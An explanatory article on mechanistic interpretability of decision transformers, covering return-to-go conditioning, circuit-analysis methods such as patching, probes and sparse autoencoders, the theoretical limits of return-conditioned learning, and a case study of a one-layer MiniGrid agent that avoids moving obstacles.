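# Mechanistic Interpretability of Decision Transformers and Other Sequence-Model Agents

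## What a decision transformer is and how its insides are studied

A decision transformer is a neural network that chooses actions by continuing a record of play. It is trained on stored trajectories, which are step-by-step logs of an earlier agent's observations, actions and rewards. It also takes an unusual input, the amount of reward that the episode should still bring in. The same weights should produce skilled play if the user enters a high number and poor play if the number is low. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method. It belongs to a wider family of sequence-model agents, whose policies (rules for choosing actions) are models trained to predict the next action in a sequence of observations and actions.

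Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a network does by the computations inside it. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) hold that success means understanding the mechanism well enough to predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach a practical goal such as controlling it. Most of the tools come from work on language models and carry over to decision transformers almost unchanged, since the architecture is nearly the same. A small agent in a simple game is also convenient to study because, unlike a language model, it has only a handful of possible outputs, and anyone can check their consequences. Researchers need to explain how a number entered at the start of an episode leads the agent to, say, turn right.

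### Reinforcement learning as sequence prediction

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives an observation $o_t$ at each step $t$, takes an action $a_t$ and gets a reward $r_t$. The goal is a high total reward. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent cannot try out actions while learning and has only a fixed set of recorded trajectories, produced by policies of any quality.

Chen and colleagues turned this into a prediction problem. For every step of every recorded episode they computed the return-to-go (RTG), the sum of the rewards from that step to the last step $T$:

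$$R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

The log already contains the rest of the episode, so this is simple addition. They then wrote each trajectory as a sequence with three tokens (input units) per step:

$$R_1, o_1, a_1, \; R_2, o_2, a_2, \; \dots, \; R_T, o_T, a_T$$

The sequence holds RTGs in place of rewards because the action should depend on reward still to come, and a list of past rewards gives no way to ask for any. The transformer reads the last $K$ steps, hence up to $3K$ tokens, under a causal mask that hides everything later in the sequence. It outputs its prediction of $a_t$ at the position of $o_t$, where $R_t$ and $o_t$ are visible and $a_t$ is not. For discrete actions the training loss is the cross-entropy, averaged over steps:

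$$L = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid R_{\le t},\, o_{\le t},\, a_{<t})$$

For continuous actions, such as joint torques, squared error takes its place.

In an invented gridworld example, the agent can move forward, turn left or turn right. Each action subtracts 1 point, and entering the goal square adds 10. The goal is one square ahead of the agent and one to its right, so the shortest route takes three actions and has a return of $-1 - 1 + 9 = 7$.

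| Step | RTG | Observation | Action | Reward | Next RTG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | goal ahead and to the right | forward | −1 | 7 − (−1) = 8 |
| 2 | 8 | goal directly to the right | turn right | −1 | 8 − (−1) = 9 |
| 3 | 9 | goal directly ahead | forward | −1 + 10 = 9 | 9 − 9 = 0 |

During training, the network predicts each of the three actions in this episode. If it gives the recorded actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the losses are 0.69, 0.36 and 0.11, which average about 0.39, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to lower this average. The loss does not favour high returns. If the agent wandered for five steps without finding the goal, that episode starts with an RTG of −5, and the network learns from the same loss to imitate it just as closely.

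At run time there is no log to sum over, so the user supplies the first RTG. This is the target return. The network outputs an action, the environment answers with a reward and a new observation, and the program subtracts:

$$R_{t+1} = R_t - r_t$$

With a target of 7 and a competent network, the episode follows the table above. But suppose the agent turns left at step 1. It loses 1 point, the rule raises the RTG to 8, and the most it can still collect from its new position is 6. The rule doesn't check whether the updated RTG is attainable, so the network now receives an input pair that no recorded episode could have contained. Users also create such mismatches on purpose. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) describes starting above the highest theoretically possible return as general practice, and Chen and colleagues set the starting RTG to about five times the best return in the dataset for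 two of their four Atari games. Anyone studying the insides of a decision transformer has to check whether the RTG values they use appeared in its training.

Behavioural cloning uses the same supervised loss without the RTG, so a network cloned from a mixture of careful and careless walkers reproduces the mixture and has no input that distinguishes the two. In actor-critic training, one output of the network (the critic) estimates future reward and the other (the actor) chooses actions. Training makes an action more likely when it turns out better than the critic's estimate. The critic usually learns by bootstrapping, which means that its training target at one step includes its own estimate for the next step, so errors can compound. Return-conditioned training has no critic and no bootstrapping, which *Decision Titan* (2026) still cites as an advantage. In an actor-critic network, reward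 affects the weights during training. A decision transformer also receives reward as an input number, which a researcher can change while holding everything else fixed.

Chen and colleagues' 2021 decision transformer matched or beat most offline algorithms of the day on Atari games and on D4RL, a collection of offline datasets for simulated robots, and they reported that the returns it obtained rose with the target return. But in one of their own controls, cloning only the best 10 per cent of the data averaged 56.7 points across the D4RL tasks, against 56.1 for the decision transformer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, names the central limitation as trajectory stitching, which means joining the good opening of one recorded episode to the good ending of another. Some later variants reintroduce value estimates to address this, according to *Conditional Sequence Modeling for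 Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Others change the architecture. In *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that neighbouring returns-to-go (RTGs) differ only by a reward already received, so the latest RTG is enough in a standard decision problem. Their version keeps RTGs out of the token sequence and uses the latest one to rescale the transformer's final output. On D4RL's medium-quality data for a hopping robot, it scored 99.4 where the original design scored 68.3 (an expert scores 100), though the gain on the corresponding data for a running robot was half a point. The change matters more for interpretability than the score does, because no attention head in the new design has access to the return, so findings about how the original design carries a return to an action cannot simply be assumed to transfer.

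### From tokens to action logits

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) developed the vocabulary used to describe what happens between a transformer's input and output, working with language models of at most two layers.

Each token first becomes a vector, its embedding. A decision transformer uses separate linear maps for RTGs, observations and actions, then adds a learned time-step vector that is the same for all three tokens of a step. Since the RTG $R$ is a single number, its linear map can only produce $R\,w + b$ for two fixed vectors $w$ and $b$, so the map's outputs for all possible RTGs lie on one straight line. The original design then applies layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales each vector to a standard size and bends the line.

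From there on, each token position carries a vector called the residual stream. Two kinds of component, attention heads and MLP layers, read from this vector and add their outputs back to it, so at any depth it equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier components. A component can't overwrite an earlier output, but it can cancel it by adding its negative.

Attention heads move information between positions. If $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, a head adds to position $i$ the vector

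$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where the attention weights $A_{ij}$ are positive and sum to 1 over the visible positions. They come from a softmax over the scores $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$. The formula separates into two parts that researchers can study one at a time. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ form the QK circuit, which settles where the head reads. The matrices $W_O$ and $W_V$ form the OV circuit, which settles what the head writes once it has read there. Heads in different layers can also combine. Elhage and colleagues found pairs in which an early head marks each token with its predecessor and a later head uses the marks to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. They called the later ones induction heads, and held them responsible for much of what small models pick up from their context.

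MLP layers apply a nonlinear function to the residual stream at each position separately. The nonlinearity lets them compute combinations such as "obstacle ahead and high RTG", but they cannot move information between tokens. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of most of their analysis because they had much less success understanding them, and called this a major weakness of the work.

A final linear map turns the residual stream at the observation token into one logit per action, a raw score that a softmax converts into a probability. The RTG enters at a different position, and only attention moves information between positions. The RTG can therefore affect the action only through attention heads, while information about the current observation can reach the output directly along the residual stream. Joseph Bloom and Paul Colognese used this difference in their study of a gridworld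 agent, *Decision Transformer Interpretability* (2023).

### Splitting a logit difference

Each action's logit is the dot product of the final residual stream with a vector for that action. Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the probabilities, so the difference between two logits tells us more than either logit alone. That difference is the dot product of the final residual stream with the difference between the two actions' vectors, which is called a preference direction.

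Take a residual stream with two dimensions. Let the vector for "forward" be $(2, 0)$ and the vector for "right" be $(0, 1)$; the forward-minus-right direction is then $(2, -1)$. Suppose that only two components have written to the observation token. The observation embedding wrote $(1, -1)$ and an attention head wrote $(-1, 3)$. Their contributions are

$$(1,-1)\cdot(2,-1) = 3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (-1,3)\cdot(2,-1) = -5$$

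which sum to −2. The full calculation agrees. The stream is $(0, 2)$, the forward logit is 0, the right logit is 2. So the embedding favours moving forward, the head opposes it more strongly, and the agent most likely turns right.

The head's contribution of −5 can be split further by token. Suppose the head places weight 0.75 on the observation token and 0.25 on the RTG token, and that at full attention its OV circuit would contribute −8 from the first and +4 from the second. The total is then $0.75 \times (-8) + 0.25 \times 4 = -5$. Swapping the two weights would change the total to +1, so a change in where a head attends can reverse an action even when its OV circuit's output for each token stays the same.

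Sums of this kind have two limitations. First, layer normalisation before the output rescales the total by an amount that depends on all the components together, so Bloom and Colognese removed it from their model to make the contributions add up exactly. Second, the sum counts only direct effects. If a head works by changing what a later MLP layer writes, the sum attributes that effect to the MLP layer.

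### Ablation and activation patching

Reading contributions off a run is observation, so researchers test a component by interfering with it. In an ablation, they replace its output with zeros, or with its average over a dataset (mean ablation), and see which behaviour disappears. Zeroing the head in the example leaves a forward-minus-right difference of +3, so the agent now prefers to move forward. If the head's average contribution were −1, mean ablation would leave +2.

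The result shows that this replacement changes behaviour on the inputs tried, but not that the head holds the mechanism. Both zeros and averages can push the network into states it would never reach by itself, an objection that *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) repeats from earlier work. A null result is also weak evidence that a head is unimportant. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe backup heads, which become active when another head fails. In one case they compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost effect, so the original head looked less than a third as important as it was.

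Activation patching replaces an activation with a more realistic value, one saved from the network's run on another input. For decision transformers, a natural pair of inputs is the same observation with two different RTGs. If the head contributes +1 under the other RTG, copying its output into the original run moves the difference from −2 to $3 + 1 = +4$, so that head alone carries enough information about the requested return to change the action.

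Heimersheim and Nanda argue that the direction of copying matters. Copying an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not tests whether the activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the behaviour depends on that activation. If an agent avoids an obstacle only when two heads are both active, restoring one head alone has no effect, but corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If the two heads are redundant, restoring either one is enough, and corrupting only one leaves the behaviour intact. A researcher who runs only one of the two experiments can therefore miss part of a circuit.

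Patching also finds only what differs between the two runs. If the observation is the same in both, patching will miss the part of the network that detects the obstacle, even if that part is essential, because its output doesn't change. The conclusion applies only to the inputs tested. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) add in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a successful intervention does not identify a unique mechanism, since other explanations may predict the same effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls for several results together before claiming a circuit: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect holds on held-out examples.

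### Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier or regression model that a researcher trains to read some property, such as "obstacle ahead", from the network's activations. High accuracy on fresh data shows that the information is there in a form the probe can extract, but not that the network uses it. A probe for the RTG at the RTG token would succeed even in an untrained decision transformer, because the RTG is the input at that position. Success at the observation token would be more informative, since some attention head must have moved the RTG there, but it still wouldn't show whether the RTG affects the action.

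A steering vector directly tests whether a direction in the model's activations influences behaviour. The researcher picks a direction, often the average difference between activations in two kinds of episode, and adds a multiple of it to the residual stream while the agent plays. In the two-dimensional example, adding $(1, 0)$ to the final stream raises the forward-minus-right difference by 2 and cancels the preference for turning right. A successful test shows influence only under the conditions tested. The network may not vary along that direction in normal play, and a large push may work by disrupting something unrelated. Joshi and colleagues also cite cases where a probe read a property accurately but steering along its direction did not reliably change what the model did.

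Both methods require the researcher to think of a property first. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to find features without that help. They are motivated by the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. For example, a plane has two dimensions but can hold three directions at 120 degrees to each other. When one feature is active at strength 1, reading along either of the other directions gives −0.5 instead of 0. This error is tolerable if features are seldom active together. Overlap also means that a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues report the same of attention heads, so any claim that one head has one job calls for caution.

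An SAE rewrites an activation $x$ as a weighted sum of directions from a large learned set:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

A common training loss is $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$ with every $f_i \ge 0$. The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second keeps most of the weights $f_i$ at zero. Researchers then look at the episodes in which a given $f_i$ is large and propose a meaning for it.

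A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives researchers a sparse description of the activations, but other such descriptions may exist, and the network's later layers may not respond to this one. Researchers still have to ablate a feature or steer with it to show that it matters. The reconstruction also loses information, sometimes a great deal. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which replacing activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a 16-million-feature SAE reduced the model's language-modelling performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. The features also depend on the SAE's training data. SAEs trained on general text had no good feature for a chat model's refusals, whereas SAEs trained on chat-formatted text did. Similarly, an SAE trained only on a decision transformer's high-return episodes could lack any feature for deliberately poor play.

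## What conditioning on a return asks the network to compute

The training loss fixes what a perfectly trained decision transformer would output. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted action probabilities equal the frequencies in the data, counted over recorded moments with the same state and the same RTG. Let $\beta(a \mid s)$ be the data policy, which is whatever mixture of behaviour produced the recordings. Let $P(g \mid s, a)$ be the probability that a recorded episode goes on to collect a return of $g$ after action $a$ in state $s$. Bayes' rule then gives the ideal policy:

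$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) starts its analysis from this formula. The formula adjusts the data policy's action probabilities, giving more weight to actions that the requested return tended to follow. In a decision transformer, $s$ stands for the whole visible history, although Wang and colleagues pointed out that past RTGs are redundant. For continuous returns, probability densities replace the two probabilities in the fraction, as shown in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

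### A habit term and a return term

Suppose the data policy goes left 80 per cent of the time. Going left yields a return of 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, while going right always yields 1.

| Action | Share of all episodes | Share with this action and return 1 | Share with this action and return 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 |
| right | 0.2 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0 |

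If the user asks for a return of 1, the ideal policy goes left and right with equal probability, because equal numbers of successful episodes went each way. If the user asks for 0, it always goes left. Right is the better action, but the policy chooses it only half the time even when the user asks for the highest possible return.

How much this lowers the average return depends on why left succeeds a quarter of the time. Left might lead to four doors, one of which hides the reward, with the data policy opening one at random. The network is still conditioned on a return of 1 when it reaches the doors, and in every recorded episode that collected 1 from there, the policy opened the same door. So the network opens that door too, and collects 1 whichever way it went at the start. But if the environment decides the reward at random after the agent goes left, no later action can help, and the network's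 average return is $0.5 \times 0.25 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.625$.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi(a \mid s, g) = \log \beta(a \mid s) + \log P(g \mid s, a) - \log P(g \mid s)$$

The last term is the same for every action, so it does not affect the softmax. The ideal logit is therefore a habit term plus a return-likelihood term. In the example, when the requested return is 1, the habit term contributes $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ to the left-minus-right difference and the return term contributes $\log(0.25/1) = -1.39$, so they cancel. When the requested return is 0, the return term for right is minus infinity, which a real network can only approximate with a very low logit.

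This suggests that some of the network's components might write the habit term and others the return term. In a small environment, a researcher can calculate both terms by counting episodes, then check whether any component's contribution to the logit difference follows either one. Changing only the latest RTG should not affect the components that write the habit term, because that term does not depend on it.

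A trained network doesn't have to compute the two terms separately. The loss constrains only their sum, so the network could store one number for each combination of state, RTG and action. The return term depends on the state and the RTG jointly, since a high RTG may favour left in one room and right in another. Adding a fixed RTG effect to a fixed observation effect can't reproduce that, so the two inputs have to interact, either in the attention scores or in an MLP layer.

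The habit term can also reflect more than a local preference, because the history may reveal which kind of episode is under way. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a simulated point moving around a wall. Some recorded paths ran upwards from the start and missed the goal, and others ran to the goal from the left. A simple return-conditioned network that read only the current state did almost as well as value-based methods at combining the two kinds of path. The decision transformer failed completely, because its history matched only episodes that had kept going up, so it did too.

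Using the RTG does not always reduce the loss much, either. In the left-right example, a network that ignores the RTG and gives left a probability of 80 per cent has an average loss of 0.50, compared with 0.28 for the ideal policy. The gap narrows when the history already reveals the action. This may partly explain why trained networks often respond weakly to the requested return, a problem that Yang and Zhang (2026) try to correct in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*.

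### When a high return is luck

Now suppose that one action always pays 1, and another pays 2 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. A user who wants the best result asks for 2. Only the gamble ever produced a 2, so $P(2 \mid s, \text{safe}) = 0$ and the ideal policy gambles every time, however rarely the data policy did. Its average return is $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$. If the data policy chose the safe action 90 per cent of the time, plain behavioural cloning would average 0.92, so conditioning on a high return makes the agent much worse. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) shows more generally that imitating actions labelled with their outcomes does not necessarily improve on the policy that produced them.

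Conditioning on a return of 2 mistakes luck in the environment for an effect of the action. In *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022) attribute the resulting optimism to modelling states and actions as a single sequence, which mixes the effects of the agent's choices with those of the environment. They warn of its danger in autonomous driving.

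Here the user could simply ask for 1 instead. That does not always work. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, built a game in which the data policy picks at random among three actions. One always pays 1. Another pays 1 half of the time but loses so heavily otherwise that it averages −2.5. Among episodes that returned exactly 1, a third took this gamble and two-thirds took the safe action, so a policy that copies them averages

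$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times(-2.5) + \tfrac{2}{3}\times 1 = -0.17$$

More data cannot help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data. When Paster and colleagues trained a decision transformer on 100,000 steps of the game, it averaged a return of −0.02 at the best target they found. A value-based method reached the maximum return of 1.

They also proved a general condition. For any outcome $z$ that occurs in the data, the ideal policy reliably achieves $z$ if and only if

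$$P(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}) = P(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, z)$$

That is, knowing how the episode ends must not change the odds of what the environment does next. In the first gamble, the chance of winning is 0.1, but among episodes that returned 2 it is 1, so the condition fails. In a deterministic environment, the action makes the next state certain, so the condition always holds. Paster and colleagues point out that the usual benchmarks, simulated robots and Atari games, are deterministic or nearly so, which hides the problem.

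Their remedy, ESPER, changes the number the network receives. It sorts episodes into groups, using a training penalty to stop the group label from helping a second network predict the next state. It then replaces each episode's return with an estimate of its group's average return. Ideally, in the first gamble, safe episodes are assigned 1 and gambles 0.2, so the highest available request selects the safe action. On a simplified version of the tile puzzle 2048, where success earns 1 point, ESPER raised the best average score from 0.57 to 0.81. Increasing the ordinary decision transformer's data from 5 to 100 per cent of 5 million frames did not change its performance.

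Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) object in *Dichotomy of Control* that ESPER does not handle randomness in rewards and gives the same label to very different behaviours with the same average return. They instead condition on a learned summary of the future, constrained to exclude information about chance, and at run time they pick the summary with the highest estimated value. Both methods bring back an estimate of average return, which the original decision transformer avoids. An interpretability result about the RTG token in a standard decision transformer would therefore concern a different quantity from the one either method feeds its network.

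### How much determinism and data the method needs

Brandfonbrener and colleagues asked how far the ideal policy can fall short of the target return. They assume episodes of $H$ steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, and three conditions:

1. From every starting state, the data policy obtains the target return with probability at least $\alpha$.
2. After any action, the reward or the next state departs from a fixed deterministic rule with probability at most $\epsilon$.
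3. The requested return falls by exactly the reward received, as in the decision transformer's subtraction rule.

If $f(s_1)$ is the target return at the starting state and $J(\pi_f)$ is the average return that the ideal policy obtains, then

$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)] - J(\pi_f) \le \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

For 10 steps with $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. If the target return is ten times rarer in the data, the bound rises to 10.2, which is uninformative because the shortfall can't exceed 10.

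When $\epsilon$ is zero, the ideal policy obtains its target return exactly for any positive $\alpha$, even if the target is the best possible return. The theorem requires only that the target return occur, although *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists expert data among the requirements. Chen and colleagues had already illustrated success without expert data on a fixed graph, where a model trained only on random walks produced shortest paths when conditioned on the highest returns.

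Slight randomness in returns can greatly reduce performance if the good action is rare in the data. In another of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, the good action returns 1 with probability $1 - \epsilon$ and the bad action does so with probability $\epsilon$, but the data policy takes the good action with probability only $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the data policy takes the bad action 99 times as often, while a return of 1 is 99 times as likely after the good action. These factors cancel, so a policy that conditions perfectly on a return of 1 chooses each action half the time. It averages 0.5, while always taking the good action would average 0.99. Conditioning on 0, the only other return in the data, gives a worse result.

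Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, later proved that such methods are near-optimal in environments sufficiently close to deterministic ones. This is compatible with the coin-toss example because the data policy there takes the good action less often as the randomness shrinks. If the policy were fixed and sometimes took that action, the failure would disappear as the randomness shrank. Štrupl and colleagues also show that small changes to a non-deterministic environment can cause abrupt jumps in performance. Their theory covers repeated rounds of acting and retraining, and a decision transformer is essentially one such round. It does not cover the effects of limited data.

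Brandfonbrener and colleagues do treat limited data. Let $\hat{\pi}_f$ be the policy learned from $N$ samples. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$J(\pi_f) - J(\hat{\pi}_f) \le k\,\frac{C H^2}{\alpha}\,(E_{\text{data}} + E_{\text{fit}})$$

Here $k$ is a fixed constant. The sampling term is $E_{\text{data}} = c^{1/2}\,\bigl(\tfrac{1}{N}\log\tfrac{|\Pi|}{\delta}\bigr)^{1/4}$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the network could represent and $c$ bounds how much log-probabilities can vary. The fitting term $E_{\text{fit}}$ is the square root of the gap between the lowest loss among those policies and the minimum possible loss. $C$ bounds how much more often the ideal policy visits a state than the data policy did, and the condition involving $\alpha$ must now hold at every state. Because of the fourth root, halving the sampling term takes 16 times as much data. Comparing the learned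 policy with the best possible one adds a further term proportional to $\epsilon H^2/\alpha$ that more data cannot remove. Yang and Zhang quote a shorter version that omits $C$, $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$, but whether the guarantee is meaningful depends on their values.

$\alpha$ can be tiny even in a deterministic environment. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, one branch gives a reward of 1 per rewarding step and another gives 0.5, but the data policy seldom takes the rewarding action on the better branch. Every positive whole-number return below $H/2$ then occurs more often on the worse branch, so requesting one of these returns favours that branch. Only a request above $H/2$ favours the better branch, and such returns occur at most once in $10^{H/2}$ episodes, or once in ten billion for 20 steps. The return term reflects what the data policy went on to collect, but choosing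 the better branch requires knowing what a better policy could have collected. A value-based method avoids this problem because it can work out the better branch from individual transitions.

In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) drop the third condition. At each state, their method requests the highest return that any recorded episode collected from that state onward. This makes stitching possible but doesn't correct for luck. In the choice between a sure 1 and a gamble that occasionally returns 2, the highest recorded return is 2, so requesting it still selects the gamble.

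### Rules, return prediction or planning

A network could compute this mapping from states and requested returns to action probabilities in several ways. It might have memorised rules. In the left-right example, two rules are enough: the network gives both actions equal logits when the RTG is 1, and strongly prefers left when it is 0. Such a network would not represent the likely return from going left. A one-layer model that avoids obstacles may need little more than rules like these.

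Alternatively, the network might contain an implicit return predictor, which estimates the returns that tend to follow each action and compares them with the requested return. Chen and colleagues' description of attention as "implicitly forming state-return associations" is consistent with this. The ideal formula requires the probability of each possible return, so a full predictor would have to estimate more than a typical critic, which estimates only the average. Brandfonbrener and colleagues note that distributional reinforcement learning trains networks to estimate return distributions explicitly.

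Or the network might plan by representing the states its actions would lead to and using them to choose an action. The Trajectory Transformer, a related 2021 model, plans with a search program that extends many candidate trajectories. A decision transformer has no such program, so any planning has to happen inside its layers as it computes a single action.

Interventions are more informative than an agent's returns or a probe for expected return, neither of which can distinguish these mechanisms. If a return predictor drives the choice, editing its estimate so that left appears to yield a higher return should make left more likely under a high request and less likely under a low one. If the network plans, editing its representation of a square two moves ahead to make the square appear blocked should change the present action, even though the observation and the RTG stay the same. A network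 of memorised rules has no such estimate or representation of a future square to edit. The same network may also use rules in familiar positions and prediction elsewhere, so researchers need to repeat these tests on combinations of state and RTG that were rare in training.

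## A one-layer agent that avoids moving obstacles

In 2023, Joseph Bloom and Paul Colognese studied a gridworld agent that has one transformer layer, takes two tokens as input and chooses among three actions. The model is small enough that Bloom could examine its components one at a time, playing the game by hand while an app displayed each component's contribution to the next action.

Bloom concluded that the agent follows memorised rules. Each rule maps an RTG and a fact about the observation to an action, such as "if the RTG is high and an obstacle is ahead, do not move forward". The evidence for this conclusion is uneven.

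### The task and the recorded play

The task belongs to MiniGrid, a Python library of small grid puzzles. Farama Foundation's *Dynamic Obstacles*, the official description, sets it in an empty room with a green goal square and several moving obstacles. The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward. The obstacles are blue balls that move at random on every step, whatever the agent does. Hitting one ends the episode with a reward of −1, and running out of time gives 0. Reaching the goal gives

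$$1 - 0.9 \times \frac{\text{steps taken}}{\text{maximum steps}}$$

A return of exactly 1 is therefore impossible, so Bloom used 0.90 as the high target. Bloom reports that walking into a wall also ends the episode with −1.

All the reward arrives on the last step, so the subtraction rule leaves the RTG unchanged during the episode. An agent with a target return of 0.90 receives an RTG of 0.90 at every step.

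The recordings came from an agent trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method. Bloom saved the episodes it produced during training, from the clumsy early ones to the competent late ones. Sampling from several agents of known skill would have been cleaner, but this was quicker. Many more episodes returned about 0.8 than about 0.3, and none returned anything between −1 and 0. The PPO agent had learned to succeed by going round the room clockwise. The decision transformer also tends to go clockwise, which Bloom attributes to the large share of such episodes in the data.

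### Two tokens and one layer

Bloom trained models with zero, one or two layers, widths of 32, 64 or 128, two or four heads, and contexts of one, three or nine time steps. The model that most reliably did well at high target returns had one layer, a width of 128, two heads and a context of a single time step. Its input includes no earlier observations or actions, but a learned time embedding encodes how many steps have passed.

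Bloom removed layer normalisation and the tanh functions that the original code applied to the input embeddings, so contributions could be summed exactly. A commenter studying a convolutional actor-critic network said his own model lacked this convenience.

Bloom also tuned the hyperparameters for interpretability and kept training long after the loss had stopped falling meaningfully, so that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, would favour general rules over memorised cases. An example command in Bloom's project documentation trains a model of this shape for 5,000 epochs. Bloom found some evidence that the model performed well long before it became interpretable, so a decision transformer whose training stops once it plays well might be harder to interpret than this one.

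Only attention moves information between tokens, so the return-to-go (RTG) can affect the action only through the two heads. Because the model has only one layer, any change in the MLP's output when the RTG changes must depend on the output of those heads.

With layer normalisation and tanh gone, a short formula describes each head. The RTG token's vector is a straight-line function of the RTG $R$, so the attention score for that token is too. A softmax over two tokens is a logistic function, which makes the attention weight on the RTG token

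$$A = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u + vR)}}$$

where $u$ and $v$ depend on the observation and the time step. The head's direct contribution to the forward-minus-right logit difference is then

$$A\,(mR + n) + (1 - A)\,h$$

Here $mR + n$ is the head's output if it attends only to the RTG token, and $h$ is its output if it attends only to the observation. The return affects both the RTG token's contribution and the attention weight on that token. The weight can act like a switch. With $u = 0$ and $v = 5$, for instance, it is below 0.01 at an RTG of −1, exactly 0.5 at 0 and about 0.99 at 0.90. A different observation can change the sign of $v$ and reverse the switch, so a single head can make the effect of the return depend on what is in front of the agent.

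### Three requests and three behaviours

To see whether the agent responded to its target return, Bloom ran 500 episodes at each of a range of targets and plotted the average return obtained against the return requested. The curve was S-shaped, whereas perfect return alignment would give a diagonal line. The curve met the diagonal near −1, where the agent reliably failed, at 0, where it usually survived until time ran out, and near 1, where it reliably reached the goal. Elsewhere the curve was far from it. With a target of 0.3, for example, the agent obtained a return closer to 0.8.

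Bloom still considered the model good enough to analyse. Targets between −1 and 0 never occurred in training, so errors there matter little. For low positive targets, Bloom argued that the agent would have to reach the goal in a precise number of steps, which is difficult when obstacles move randomly. A commenter objected that the randomness should average out, so an agent aiming for 14 steps might take anywhere from 10 to 18 but still average 14.

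Bloom accepted that this might hold with unlimited data, but offered a different explanation. The recordings contained few low positive returns, and finishing at the wrong time probably adds much less to the model's loss than failing when it should succeed. This second explanation is more convincing because the model receives the information it needs, both the RTG and the step number. If the time limit in the reward formula was 300 steps, the length at which Bloom cut off episodes, a return of 0.90 means arriving after about 33 steps and a return of 0.3 means arriving after about 233. To get the lower return, the agent would have to waste about 200 steps before heading for the goal. It could learn to do that, but it would need enough examples. A larger model that Bloom trained for another task also failed to learn how return relates to completion time, according to *A Mechanistic Interpretability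 Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* (2023).

The agent therefore has three modes of play, and within the successful mode it can do little to adjust how well it performs. Bloom described the modes by what the agent avoids.

| | RTG −1 | RTG 0 | RTG 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids walls | yes | yes | yes |
| Avoids obstacles | no | yes | yes |
| Avoids the goal | yes | yes | no |

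At an RTG of 0, the agent has to avoid both the obstacles and the goal, since a collision or a success would give the wrong return. The boundary between modes is less certain than the table suggests. Elsewhere in the write-up, Bloom says the agent won't walk into obstacles above an RTG of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, which seems to conflict with the "yes" at 0.

The first row is also odd because the agent avoids walls even when the requested return is −1, which walking into a wall would achieve. An ideal return-conditioned policy would copy the recorded failures at that return, so one possible reason is that few of them ended at a wall. Wall avoidance is the same at all three RTGs, so the habit term of the ideal logit can account for it entirely, and the network can compute it from the observation alone. Obstacle avoidance and goal avoidance both change with the RTG, so they must involve attention.

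### Removing one component at a time

Bloom mean-ablated each head, and then the MLP layer, and observed the agent's behavior. Zeroing the outputs gave similar results. For each component, Bloom published an example in which the intact agent almost never moved forward.

| Component ablated | Situation | Probability of moving forward after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Head 0 | RTG −1, facing the goal from above | 0.48 |
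| Head 1 | RTG 0.90, facing an obstacle | 0.90 |
| MLP layer | RTG −1, facing the goal from the left | 0.88 |

Removing head 1 makes an agent that normally avoids the ball walk into it nine times out of ten. Removing head 0 has a milder effect. The agent moves into the goal about half the time and otherwise turns left (probability 0.28) or right (0.24).

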